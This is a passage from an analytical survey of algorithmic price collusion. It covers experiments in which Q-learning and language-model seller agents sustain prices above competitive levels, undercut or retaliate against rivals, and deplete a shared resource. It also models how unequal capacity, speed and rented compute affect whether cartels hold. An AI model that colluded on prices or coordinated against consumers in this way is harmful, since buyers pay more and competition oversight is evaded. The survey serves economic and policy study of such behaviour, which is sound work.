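The penalty may be a useful way to prevent collusion, but its success is weak evidence that punishment caused the high prices. Sivachandran and Paleja assume that it did. Their penalty also discourages ordinary competitive responses to a rival's price. At a strength that worked, it could take up to 0.20 from an agent's reward each period, which is large given that moving from competition to full collusion raises each seller's profit only from about 0.22 to 0.34. They acknowledge that two agents could avoid the penalty by always charging a high price and never retaliating, and they added the made-up experiences to make this less likely.

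*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2026) provides better evidence that retaliation can matter. Its pricing agents use neural networks instead of tables and observe whether their rival has recently raised or lowered its price. They learned to cut their prices after a rival's cut and to follow a rival's increase, which looks much more like the behavior of a human cartel. Prices averaged about 12% above the competitive level.

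Banerjee then protected sellers that made deep price cuts by temporarily guaranteeing them some customers. This protection made a previously unprofitable forced price cut profitable, and agents trained under the scheme charged only about 6% more than the competitive price. The scheme also worked when the sellers had different costs, though it closed 36% of the gap between the learned and competitive prices instead of 47%.

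However, the agents' behaviour was partly built in, because they could choose only among six moves defined relative to the rival's current price, such as matching it or undercutting it by one step. Their prices therefore tended to follow the rival's. The forced-cut test also does not show whether a more elaborate form of cheating would have been profitable even without the protection.

### Would unequal punishment power lower prices?

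Some simulated sellers reach high prices without being able to make threats. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers that estimate demand from their own past prices and sales, then charge whatever price looks most profitable now. The sellers ignore their rivals' prices and the future, yet their prices end up above the competitive level.

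Making cheating harder to punish need not lower prices if an agent never discovers that cheating is profitable. In the 80/20/20 group, for example, a large seller that had stopped experimenting might keep charging 1 even if it would profit from undercutting. Inequality could still affect prices by changing what the agents learn, but the threshold k_n/K wouldn't describe that effect.

Even agents that experiment may have little reason to cheat. Frick found that in simulations where punishment didn't support the high prices, cheating for one period typically raised profits by only hundredths of a percent.

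*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports that most of the widely used learning algorithms in its experiments converged to competitive prices. High prices appeared only when all the sellers used the same version of certain algorithms, and disappeared as the number of sellers grew. This suggests that differences between sellers' algorithms could affect prices even if their capacities are equal, for instance when language-model agents face Q-learning agents.

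The number of available prices can also matter. In the audit, increasing it from 15 to 200 without lengthening the training reduced the average price from 64% to 23% of the way to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 possible prices, so the size of this effect depends on the set-up.

### Sellers with limited stock

*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) includes capacity limits in its simulations. Two airlines sell tickets for flights on the same route and day. Each has a fixed number of seats to sell over 20 periods, after which any unsold seats are worthless. In the main simulations, each airline has enough seats to sell an average of 440 per period, compared with the 365 it would sell per period at the monopoly price.

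The demand formula gives the following profits per period. In the last column, one airline undercuts in all 20 periods while its rival keeps charging the monopoly price.

| Average stock per period | Both compete | Both collude | One undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 222 | 338 | 411 |
| 440 | 305 | 338 | 373 |

Limited stock cuts the gain from undercutting from 73 to 35, because the airline that undercuts runs out of seats. But it also cuts each airline's loss from a return to competition from 116 per period to 33. If the airlines repeated the whole 20-period market forever and punished cheating with ordinary competition, the critical discount factor δ* would rise from about 0.39 to just over 0.5.

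Friedrich and colleagues found that smaller stocks led to less collusion, measured relative to the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. They attribute this to how the agents learn. To collude, the agents have to raise their prices together, although each could earn more by undercutting the other. With less stock, the competitive price is closer to the monopoly price, and the researchers spread the same 15 prices over this narrower range. The prices that each agent would find most profitable are then more steps apart, which makes it harder for the agents to raise prices together. The effect may therefore depend on how the researchers chose the prices available to the agents.

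Less collusion also doesn't necessarily mean cheaper tickets. The competitive price is 1.69 with 440 seats per period and only 1.47 with unlimited stock.

The agents colluded even though a known final period should make collusion impossible for fully rational players. One kind of agent captured 43% of the available gain and another captured 23%. The second kind learned to undercut near the end, when its rival had no time to respond. When an agent was forced to cut its price earlier in the market, its total profit was almost unchanged and its rival lost 0.2%. Retaliation therefore cancelled the gain from cheating but left the cheating agent hardly worse off.

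Friedrich and colleagues tested unequal stocks once, giving one airline 440 seats per period and the other 400. The airline with fewer seats charged more, and the average gain from collusion was 44%, compared with 43% for equal stocks. They conclude that small differences don't prevent collusion. The capacity model would predict a similar result, since the larger airline's share of total capacity rises only from 50% to 52%. It would be more revealing to test stocks as unequal as 80/20/20 and calculate whether the largest seller could profit by cheating.

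### Sellers with unequal speed

Real sellers also differ in how quickly they can change prices, which may affect their power to punish much as capacity does. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, used hourly data from five large online retailers and found that the retailers changed prices at different regular intervals, ranging from several times an hour to once a week. The published version, Brown and MacKay (2023), shows that simple algorithms can raise prices in such markets even without collusion.

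In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) consider what happens if the faster seller can also commit to a pricing rule. It picks a target price for itself and another for its slower rival. If the rival charges its target price, the faster seller keeps its own price high. If the rival charges anything else, the faster seller immediately switches to the price that earns it the most given the rival's price. The rival can't change its price again until the next period.

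In the example, production costs nothing and each seller sells 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price. The table covers the case where the fast seller responds instantly.

| | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's profit | Slow seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fast responses without a lasting rule | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
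| Fast responses with a lasting rule | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Full collusion | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The slow seller cares only about its profit in the current period, so ordinary collusion is impossible. But the fast seller punishes deviations within that period. The slow seller's best deviation is to charge 1.14. The fast seller then cuts its price to 1.05, and the slow seller earns 0.76, exactly what it would earn by charging 2.15. It therefore has no reason to refuse the higher price, even though nearly all the benefit goes to its rival.

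Here, unequal punishment power raises prices instead of making collusion fragile. In the capacity model, the largest member is hard to punish and needs a reason not to cheat. The fast seller is also hard to punish and would gain by cheating. With its rival charging 2.15, it could cut its price to about 1.38 and earn 1.44 instead of 1.21. Its lasting rule prevents this, so the slow seller doesn't need to deter it with threats. If the fast seller could change its rule at any time, the slow seller would expect to be undercut, and prices would fall to those in the second row of the table.

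The fast seller can also punish easily, unlike a large seller in a price war, because its response to a rival's deviation is the most profitable price it can then charge.

The fast seller can benefit even if it responds with a delay. If it commits to its rule permanently, it earns more than under full collusion as long as its response is in force for more than about half of each period. For example, if a rival updates its price hourly and the fast seller responds 15 minutes later, the response is in force three-quarters of the time.

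Brown and MacKay also consider a slow seller that doesn't know the fast seller's pricing rule. It sees only its own prices and profits, and keeps adjusting its price in whichever direction seems to raise its profit. When the slow seller tries a lower price, the fast seller quickly cuts its own, so the slow seller gains few customers and learns that price cuts don't raise its profit. In their simulations with a learning rival, prices rapidly approached the levels the fast seller was aiming for.

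Some evidence from real markets suggests that unequal speed raises prices. Brown and MacKay cite a study of a petrol retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer monitor and respond quickly to rivals. The study found that differences in how often retailers changed their prices had made petrol more expensive.

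## Experiments with language-model agents of unequal strength

In each period, a language-model agent receives written instructions and a record of recent prices and sales, and replies with a price. Unlike a Q-learning agent, it has no table of estimated profits. It has already learned from a vast amount of text, including economics textbooks, so it can reach high prices within a few hundred periods.

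No pricing experiment appears to have given language-model agents different capacities. The closest evidence comes from experiments with sellers that differ in patience, information, model size, provider or cost, and from a game about a shared resource.

### Differences in patience and information

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most varied tests, reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They used the same two-seller market as Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Most of their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download. They told each agent to maximise its discounted profit and gave it its discount factor, but not the demand formula.

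Each pairing played 10 runs of up to 1,000 periods. A run ended early if the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row.

| Pair | Average price | Rise over the competitive price | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents (δ = 0.95) | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two short-sighted agents (δ = 0) | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
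| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Language model and Q-learning agent with fixed rules | 1.51 | 2% | Never settled |
| Language model and Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | Never settled |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |

When one agent is more patient than the other, the pair's price is about halfway between the price set by two patient agents and the price set by two impatient ones. The difference in patience therefore doesn't seem to reduce collusion beyond lowering the pair's average patience. Keppo and colleagues conclude instead that the difference itself disrupts collusion, which is consistent with the theory that a group can collude only if its least patient member is patient enough.

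Most of the 10% rise doesn't require collusion either. A short-sighted seller's best price goes up when its rival charges more. In this market, a patient seller that expects this response does best by charging about 1.64, and the short-sighted one then charges about 1.54. These prices average 8% above the competitive level, even though neither seller threatens the other. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60.

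Unequal information is closer to unequal punishment power, because a seller can't reliably punish a price cut it doesn't see. In the simple model behind this test, a seller notices its rival's price cut with probability ρ. The rival then needs a discount factor of at least

gain from cheating ÷ (gain from cheating + ρ × loss per period when punished).

For two sellers without capacity limits who share 100 buyers, the gain and the loss are both 50. The threshold is 0.50 if the other seller always notices a cut, 0.67 if it notices half the time, and 0.91 if it notices one time in ten. Each seller's threshold depends on how often its rival notices a cut, so the better-informed seller is harder to discipline.

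The agents' behaviour fitted this in the run described in detail. The less informed agent held its price at 1.60, and the other learned that it could safely undercut and settled at 1.55. But Keppo and colleagues didn't test a pair in which both agents lacked information, so the lower prices might come from having less information overall rather than from the inequality.

The Q-learning results have a similar problem. The Q-learning agents had first trained against each other, and the high prices of such agents also fall when they meet Q-learning agents from a different training run. The unfamiliar partner may therefore explain more of the fall in prices than the different kind of algorithm does. The prices in these two rows are also the lower of the two sellers' prices in the last period, so they aren't fully comparable with those in the other rows.

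Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, a more capable OpenAI model, using five runs per pairing. Prices were 57% above the competitive level with two patient agents, 36% above it with unequal patience and 42% above it with unequal information. They see the same pattern in these results, but the two patient agents' price of 2.31 was well above the monopoly price. If both sellers charge that much, each earns about 0.24 per period, barely more than the 0.22 it would earn by competing. The pair with unequal patience charged about 2.00, which gives each seller about 0.33, close to the maximum of 0.34. Inequality therefore probably raised these agents' profits, although it lowered their prices.

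### A larger model against a smaller one

The 32-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models eventually charged almost as much as two large models, but took more than twice as long to settle. Keppo and colleagues explain this by the larger model leading and the smaller one following. In the run they describe, the larger model changed its price 48 times in the first 344 rounds and the smaller one 83 times. The smaller model's price gradually moved towards the larger model's. The larger model then undercut it slightly, charging 1.75 against about 1.80. At those prices the larger model earns about 0.34 per period and the smaller one 0.30.

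Without a test of two 14-billion-parameter models, we can't tell whether the delay came from the difference in size or from the smaller model being slow to settle.

Running sellers on models of different capability does not by itself give them different capacities. Both sellers faced the same demand and costs, and neither had a capacity limit. If both charge 1.80, either one can raise its profit from 0.33 to 0.36 by undercutting for one period, and either one loses about 0.10 per period if they then go back to competing. The critical discount factor is therefore about 0.26 for both, whichever models they run on. A seller with a better model might find out sooner that undercutting is profitable, or plan a more effective price war, but it can't serve more buyers than its rival.

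The experiment therefore tests whether agents of unequal ability can find and keep a high price, but not what happens when one member is too large for the others to punish.

Keppo and colleagues cite the 2002 paper by Compte, Jenny and Rey among works in which structured differences between firms help collusion. But that paper's main result for limited capacity is that differences between firms hinder collusion. The exception, for groups with a lot of idle capacity, doesn't involve leaders and followers.

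A direct test would limit how much each agent can sell, ideally in a market where buyers go to the cheapest seller first, as in the capacity model. Agents could still collude in such a market. According to *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), language-model agents can sustain high prices even when the cheapest seller wins every customer, depending on how their owners set them up and which competitors they face.

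### Agents that differ in how they respond to a price cut

Sellers with the same capacity can still differ in their willingness to punish. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) compared four inexpensive models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each market had four sellers with equal costs and demand. The sellers all used the same model, were split evenly between two models, or each used a different one. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 periods per run.

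Four Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that full collusion would bring, four Gemini sellers 72%, and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers earned less than they would have by competing, mostly because their prices drifted far above the monopoly level.

Mixing models had no consistent effect. Sellers in mixed markets captured 31% of the possible gain on average, compared with 40% in markets where all sellers used the same model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92%, the most of any combination, while sellers in a market with one of each kind captured 2%.

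Gemini kept prices high but didn't benefit most from them. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small difference gave the DeepSeek sellers 87% of the possible gain and the Gemini sellers 59%. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers lowered their prices in the period after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, compared with 18% for Claude and 31% for DeepSeek.

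Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm supports a high price and others sell more by charging slightly less. The DeepSeek sellers resemble the outsiders in Bos and Harrington's partial cartels, but they had no capacity limit, so a deeper price cut would have won them more sales. If all four sellers charge the monopoly price of 2.05 and one cuts its price to 1.50, its profit for that period rises from 0.20 to 0.34. It is unclear why the DeepSeek sellers cut their prices by only a few cents, since their rivals rarely retaliated.

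In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested retaliation more directly. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Of the nine pricing agents that acted on written instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, whereas a seller interested only in current profit would have matched about 37% of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

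The other agents often wrote about price wars but never started one. In Keppo and colleagues' run with unequal models, the larger model mentioned avoiding a price war 97 times before round 345. Tran and Yu's results suggest that these mentions are weak evidence that it would have fought one.

Training can also produce agents that charge the same prices but differ in whether they punish price cuts. Tran and Yu trained copies of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of scripted rival. One always copied the model's last price. The model learned to keep its price high against this rival but didn't learn to respond to price cuts, because the rival never cut first. The other frequently undercut the model, which usually learned to match the cuts.

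When Tran and Yu then paired each kind of agent with a copy of itself, both kinds could charge about twice their cost and earn equally high profits. A 10% price cut against the first kind was profitable in all three training runs. With the second kind, high prices lasted and the same cut lost money in four of nine runs. Even in those four, the threat of punishment was weak, because cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

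None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5.5, the most capable model Tran and Yu tested, took part only in a trading game, where it behaved competitively and didn't punish its rival.

### Unequal costs and market shares

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) gave five sellers, all agents running on the older GPT-4, starting market shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. The agents chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs.

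In three runs of 300 periods, the four largest sellers produced less than they would in the one-shot equilibrium, while the smallest produced more. Prices averaged 12% to 32% above the one-shot level, and the smallest seller earned more than twice its one-shot profit. Mason's experiment with people had a similar result.

The smallest agent could have behaved this way without considering whether anyone would punish it. This explanation is simpler than Deshpande and Jacobson's suggestion that the agent recognised it was too small to upset the arrangement. The sellers' market shares reflect their costs, and at the competitive price of 1, the largest has a unit cost of 0.65 and the smallest 0.95. A 12% price rise therefore more than triples the smallest seller's profit per unit, from 0.05 to 0.17. If the other sellers cut their combined output from 95 to 84, the smallest seller's most profitable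 output for that period doubles from 5 to 10.

Deshpande and Jacobson then replaced the two largest sellers with programs that always chose the most profitable response to the previous period's output. Prices fell almost to the competitive level, and the smallest seller, which had been producing far more than its one-shot output, no longer did so. High prices in this market therefore depended on restraint by the large sellers. But the experiment has no group of five equal sellers for comparison, so it can't show whether inequality made collusion easier or harder. It also doesn't limit any seller's capacity.

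Other evidence on unequal sellers is mixed. Keppo and colleagues report that a 2024 experiment by Fish and colleagues found high prices even when one seller's product was better than the other's. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) analyses a game in which each seller chooses a type of pricing strategy. Collusion no longer persisted when one seller's unit cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, because the low-cost seller had more to gain by cheating. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents kept colluding with a larger cost gap, but they couldn't choose among ready-made strategies.

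One language-model experiment includes a capacity limit of 100, but the reported design doesn't vary it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) repeats a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues in which two sellers can each make the same two products, and each has lower costs for a different one. In the original study, the agents divided the market in all 10 runs, with each withdrawing from the product its rival made more cheaply. The cost differences mirror each other, so neither seller is stronger overall.

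Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that automatic penalties from outside the market reduced severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a ban in the agents' instructions had no reliable effect. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, by contrast, telling two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion lowered their price from 2.31 to 1.04. The results may differ because of the models, the markets or the wording of the instructions. Neither comparison involved agents with unequal power to punish one another.

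### An agent that can take more than the others

The closest test of unequal capacity involves a shared resource instead of a market. In Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents running on the same model draw on a pool of 120 units for up to 12 rounds. Each can take up to 30 units per round. Whatever remains then doubles, up to 120, but the pool collapses if fewer than 12 units are left. An agent's payoff each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains.

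In one unequal version, a "boss" has the same limit as everyone else but chooses after seeing what the others took. In another, a "king" also chooses last and has no limit. The table shows how often the pool survived all 12 rounds for six models, with five runs of each version.

| Model | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
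| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Average survival falls from 90% with equal agents to 47% with a boss and 23% with a king. Much of the drop therefore occurs without extra capacity, which only the king has. Comparing the boss with the king isolates the effect of capacity better than comparing equal agents with the king, because the boss and king both move last and differ only in their limits and role names.

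This doesn't mean that the king's extra capacity protected it from punishment. If all four agents take 15 units each, the remaining 60 double to 120, and each agent earns 20 in every round. If the king instead takes all 75 units that the others have left, it earns 25 once and nothing afterwards. Taking everything in any round but the last therefore reduces the king's total earnings, even if nobody retaliates. In successful runs with GPT-4o and o3, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the final one. In the failed runs, extra capacity seems to have given the agents more opportunity to plan badly.

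Some public-goods experiments let language-model agents pay to punish one another, including those in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), where reasoning models tended to free-ride. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), how much an agent was punished was almost unrelated to how much it punished others in the next round, with correlations between −0.13 and +0.12. In Bone and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, human players often retaliated. Neither language-model study appears to have made one agent's punishments stronger than another's, as Bone and colleagues did with people.

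## What plays the part of capacity for AI agents

Borah's "king" could take more than the other agents because Borah wrote that into the rules. In a real market, an AI agent has no factory or warehouse, and an operator can get more work done by starting more copies of it. To apply the capacity model to AI agents, we need to find something that limits them the way capacity limits a firm.

In the model of Compte and colleagues, capacity has four important properties:

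- It limits what a member can gain by cheating.
- The rivals' capacities add up, and their total determines how much profit a cheat keeps.
- Every member knows everyone's capacity, so the group can work out whether a threat is strong enough.
- It stays the same for as long as a punishment lasts.

### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Does it limit what a cheat can take? | Do the rivals' amounts add up to limit what a cheat keeps? | Do the others know it? | Does it stay fixed during a punishment? |
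|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for running copies | Yes | Yes, if all the copies can do the same jobs | Roughly | Only if nobody can rent more |
| Customers or tasks already held | Yes, because a cheat can't take customers bound to a rival | No | Sometimes | Until contracts expire |
| Speed of reaction | It limits how long cheating pays | No | Often, from past reactions | Usually |
| Model capability | Only if some jobs are too hard | No, because several weak models may not equal a strong one | Partly, from public tests | Until an operator switches models |
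| Access to information | No | No, though members can share what they see | Rarely | Until someone's access changes |
| Permissions and budgets | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Until the operator changes them |
| Control of an input the others need | Only the rivals' gains | No | Usually | Until the others find a substitute |

Computing power is the closest equivalent to capacity for AI agents. An operator with enough chips for 20 copies of an agent can do a limited number of jobs a day, and its rivals can combine their own copies to replace it. Permissions and budgets can also limit output, for example by letting an agent accept at most 200 jobs a day. But the operator can raise that limit in seconds, so it only weakly constrains the operator.

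Customers under contract can protect a cheat even if its rivals have plenty of capacity. Suppose a large operator has long contracts at the full price for 600 of the 1,000 jobs in its market. It earns 600 a day from them whatever its rivals do. A seller without contracts would be equally safe if its rivals could serve only 400 of the 1,000 customers, but those rivals could reduce its profit by expanding. The large operator's rivals can't reduce its contract income by adding capacity until the contracts expire.

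Capability also protects a seller if jobs differ in difficulty. If only the largest operator's model can do 600 of the 1,000 jobs, its rivals can't take those jobs by running more copies of a weaker model. The experiment with larger and smaller models had no such jobs.

Access to information affects whether anyone notices cheating, but a seller that sees a price cut still needs enough capacity to punish it.

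An operator that controls an input can punish without a price war. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists ways for a platform to discourage collusion, such as taking away an agent's tools, closing its communication channels, or excluding it from valuable transactions. A cartel member that ran the platform could use the same measures against a member that cheated. It would lose few sales by excluding a rival, so it should be more willing to punish than a large seller that has to cut all its prices. The other members could not use these measures against the platform's owner.

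Idowu and colleagues also point out that an operator can copy an agent, change it slightly or restart it at almost no cost. A ban on one version may therefore have no effect on the next. A price war is harder to escape this way because it lowers the profits of every version that sells in the market.

### Renting more computing power

Suppose three operators' agents compete for 1,000 jobs a day. Customers will pay up to 1 per job, and doing a job costs nothing. The operators have enough computing power for 800, 200 and 200 jobs. The table shows what happens if some of them can rent more, assuming they divide the jobs in proportion to relevant capacity, including what they can rent.

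| Who can rent | Relevant capacities | Gain from cheating, as a share of normal sales | Largest loss per day the group can impose | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 800/200/200 | 20% | 10% | 0.67 |
| The two small operators, up to 500 jobs each | 800/500/500 | 80% | 100% | 0.44 |
| The large operator, without limit | 1,000/200/200 | 40% | 16% | 0.71 |
| All three, without limit | 1,000/1,000/1,000 | 200% | 100% | 0.67 |

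When the small operators can do 500 jobs each, they can serve the whole market together and wipe out the large operator's profit. Cheating becomes more tempting for everyone, but the punishment grows by more, so collusion gets easier. If all three can rent without limit, they become equal. The punishment is no harsher, but each can take the whole market by cheating, so the threshold returns to 0.67, where it was before anyone could rent.

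The threshold falls to 0.44 only if the operators also divide the jobs differently. Before renting, the large operator does 667 jobs and the small ones do 167 each. If they keep this division once each small operator has access to enough computing power for 500 jobs, a small operator can triple its sales by cheating. The threshold then stays at 0.67, but the small operators are now the ones most tempted to cheat. To lower it to 0.44, the large operator would have to cut its own sales to 444 jobs, which it might well refuse to do.

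Renting also costs money. Suppose it costs 0.50 per job and the small operators won't work at a loss. The most they can threaten is to serve every customer at a price of 0.50. The large operator can undercut them slightly and earn almost 400 a day, so they can't take away all its profit. If renting costs 0.75 or more, it doesn't strengthen their threat, because the large operator would earn at least the 600 a day it could secure if they didn't rent. The small operators could accept losses for a few days to restore collusion, but they would need a good reason to expect it to return.

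The other operators would also find it harder to punish the large operator if they rented their extra computing power from it. It could stop renting to them as soon as they started a price war, leaving each with capacity for 200 jobs. The rented capacity would still add to their temptation to cheat, but they couldn't use it to punish the large operator.

### Is there enough to rent?

The world supply of agents hardly limits a small operator in a market like this one. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, estimate how many agents could run at once on the chips that manufacturers can produce from 2025 through 2027, given memory supplies. They put the number at tens to hundreds of millions with the most capable models, and about 1.9 billion with a cheaper one. If each agent does ten jobs a day, a small operator needs only 30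 more to expand from 200 daily jobs to 500.

A leading AI developer would find it much harder to double its capacity at short notice. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. To replace even half of that capacity during a price war, a rival would have to find billions of dollars' worth of chips at once. The capacity analogy therefore fits competition between developers better than competition between businesses that use their models.

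Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, separates the capacity to run agents from raw computing power, which grew only 2.6 times. δ* depends on capacity relative to demand, so it would not change if demand and every operator's capacity all grew 4.6 times. The next table holds demand at 1,000 jobs and the large operator's share of total capacity at two-thirds.

| Total capacity, compared with demand | Capacities | δ* |
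|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 800/200/200 | 0.67 |
| 2 times | 1,333/333/333 | 0.60 |
| 3 times | 2,000/500/500 | 0.50 |
| 6 times | 4,000/1,000/1,000 | 0.67 |

As in the earlier groups with a lot of idle capacity, excess capacity makes collusion easier until the small operators can serve the whole market, which here happens when capacity reaches three times demand. Beyond that, more capacity only gives them more reason to cheat. In a severe shortage, the operators have no need to collude.

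Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) pointed towards a shortage of computing capacity. It estimated that demand for tokens (the pieces of text that models process) was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Epoch AI considers these estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large their models are. By then, Anthropic had already reduced some users' quotas at peak hours.

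Evidence from November is mixed on whether AI chips were still scarce. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated on 18 November, still described demand as exceeding supply, but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply. Rental prices moved in different directions. An hour on Nvidia's B200 chip cost $9.52 on 28 November, and an hour on the B300 cost $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

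Li and Bye give a rough idea of how large a future glut could be. If a fifth of the new computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. On recent trends, the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If idle capacity accounted for the whole gap, capacity would be 2.6 to 5.3 times demand, and δ* in the example would be between 0.50 and 0.64. This is only an illustration, because prices would probably fall long before then.

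An operator's location may also affect how much computing power it can rent. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These national totals don't show how much each company owns, but they are a reason not to assume that every operator has equal access to a world market.

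### How quickly the others react

So far, the example has assumed that the others need a day to respond to cheating. If they need τ days, a cheat collects its gain for τ days before the punishment starts. It stays loyal if

gain × (1 + δ + … + δ^(τ−1)) ≤ loss × (δ^τ + δ^(τ+1) + …).

Adding up both sides and simplifying gives δ^τ ≥ δ*, where δ* is the threshold when the reaction takes one day. The new threshold is therefore

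**δ* to the power 1/τ.**

The table gives the daily discount factor that an equal and an unequal group would need.

| Time needed to react | 400/400/400 | 800/200/200 |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| One day | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| One week | 0.855 | 0.944 |
| 30 days | 0.964 | 0.987 |
| One year | 0.997 | 0.999 |

An operator that discounts profits by 10% a year has a daily discount factor of about 0.9997. That is high enough for both groups to sustain collusion even if they need a year to react. Inequality still raises the threshold, but both thresholds are so far below the operators' patience that the difference doesn't matter.

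Taken literally, the model implies that tiny members can discipline a huge one. If the small members react within a day, the group can collude even when their combined capacity is only about 0.03% of the largest member's. In a market of 1,000 jobs a day, for example, the group could collude even if the largest operator could do every job and the others together could do only one every three or four days.

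That result is hard to take seriously. If its rivals can do 0.3 jobs a day between them, the large operator would gain about 0.3 jobs once by cheating and lose about 0.00009 jobs on each later day. A trivial cost of monitoring prices, or a small mistake in estimating demand, would matter far more than that. The calculation gives good reason to doubt that moderate inequality in capacity would make a patient, fast-reacting group fail, but it doesn't show that nearly powerless rivals could control a much larger operator.

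Compte and colleagues cite work by Gertner (1994) in which unequal capacities may prevent firms from colluding perfectly even when they can respond to price cuts immediately. One possible reason is that a large seller may not want to respond. If one of the small operators in the 800/200/200 group cuts its price to 0.95, it fills its capacity and leaves the large operator with 640 jobs at a price of 1, which earn it 640. If the large operator matches the cut, it keeps its usual 667 jobs but earns only 633, so it would do better that day not to match.

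Members of a group can also differ in reaction speed, as they do in Brown and MacKay's model, so the group's average speed is a poor guide to who can punish whom.

### What could make inequality matter again

A patient operator might still cheat for a one-time prize worth much more than a few days of extra sales, such as a contract that lets it dominate another market. At a discount factor of 0.9997, the threat of permanently lower profits would deter the large operator in the 800/200/200 group from cheating for a prize worth up to about eight months of the whole market's revenue. In the 400/400/400 group, each member could lose twice as much per day, so the limit would be about 17 months. Inequality therefore matters for prizes between those two amounts, which would be enough to make the large operator cheat but not a member of the equal group.

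If the market has a chance q of closing each day, an operator gives tomorrow's profits a weight of only δ × (1 − q). With one-day reactions, the unequal group breaks up only when q reaches about a third. With 30-day reactions, it breaks up at 1.3%, when the market would last 76 days on average. The equal group stays together up to 3.6%, or an average of 28 days.

An operator that replaces its agent with a newer model still wants next year's profits and can instruct the new agent to continue the arrangement, so replacement doesn't necessarily bring the end of the arrangement closer. But if the operator rewards each agent only for profits earned before its replacement, the agent has much less to lose and may behave more like the short-sighted agents that Keppo and colleagues tested.

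Idowu and colleagues note that competition experts often recommend sealed bids because a cartel member can undercut the others without immediate detection. In a simple model, however, occasional detection is enough to deter patient sellers from undercutting. With a discount factor of 0.9997, the large operator would keep to the cartel agreement even if its rivals noticed only one in 1,900 of its price cuts.

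False alarms are a bigger problem, and fast reactions don't help much if the sellers can't tell low demand from cheating. In Garrod and Olczak's model, false alarms raise the threshold to (k_n/K) ÷ (1 − f), where f is the chance that low demand alone sets off a price war. If f is above one-third, the 800/200/200 group can't collude however patient its members are. An equal group could still collude with false alarms in up to two-thirds of periods.

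Capacity can shift during a price war. Suppose the large operator can outbid the small ones for half of their computing power. The small operators can then serve only 200 customers between them, so the large one can charge the other 800 the full price. It earns more from the price war than the 667 it earned while colluding, so it will break the collusion however patient it is. Rivals that rent computing power on short terms are especially exposed, since the owner or a higher bidder can take it away when they most need it to punish the large operator.

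### A bloc that bargains with humans

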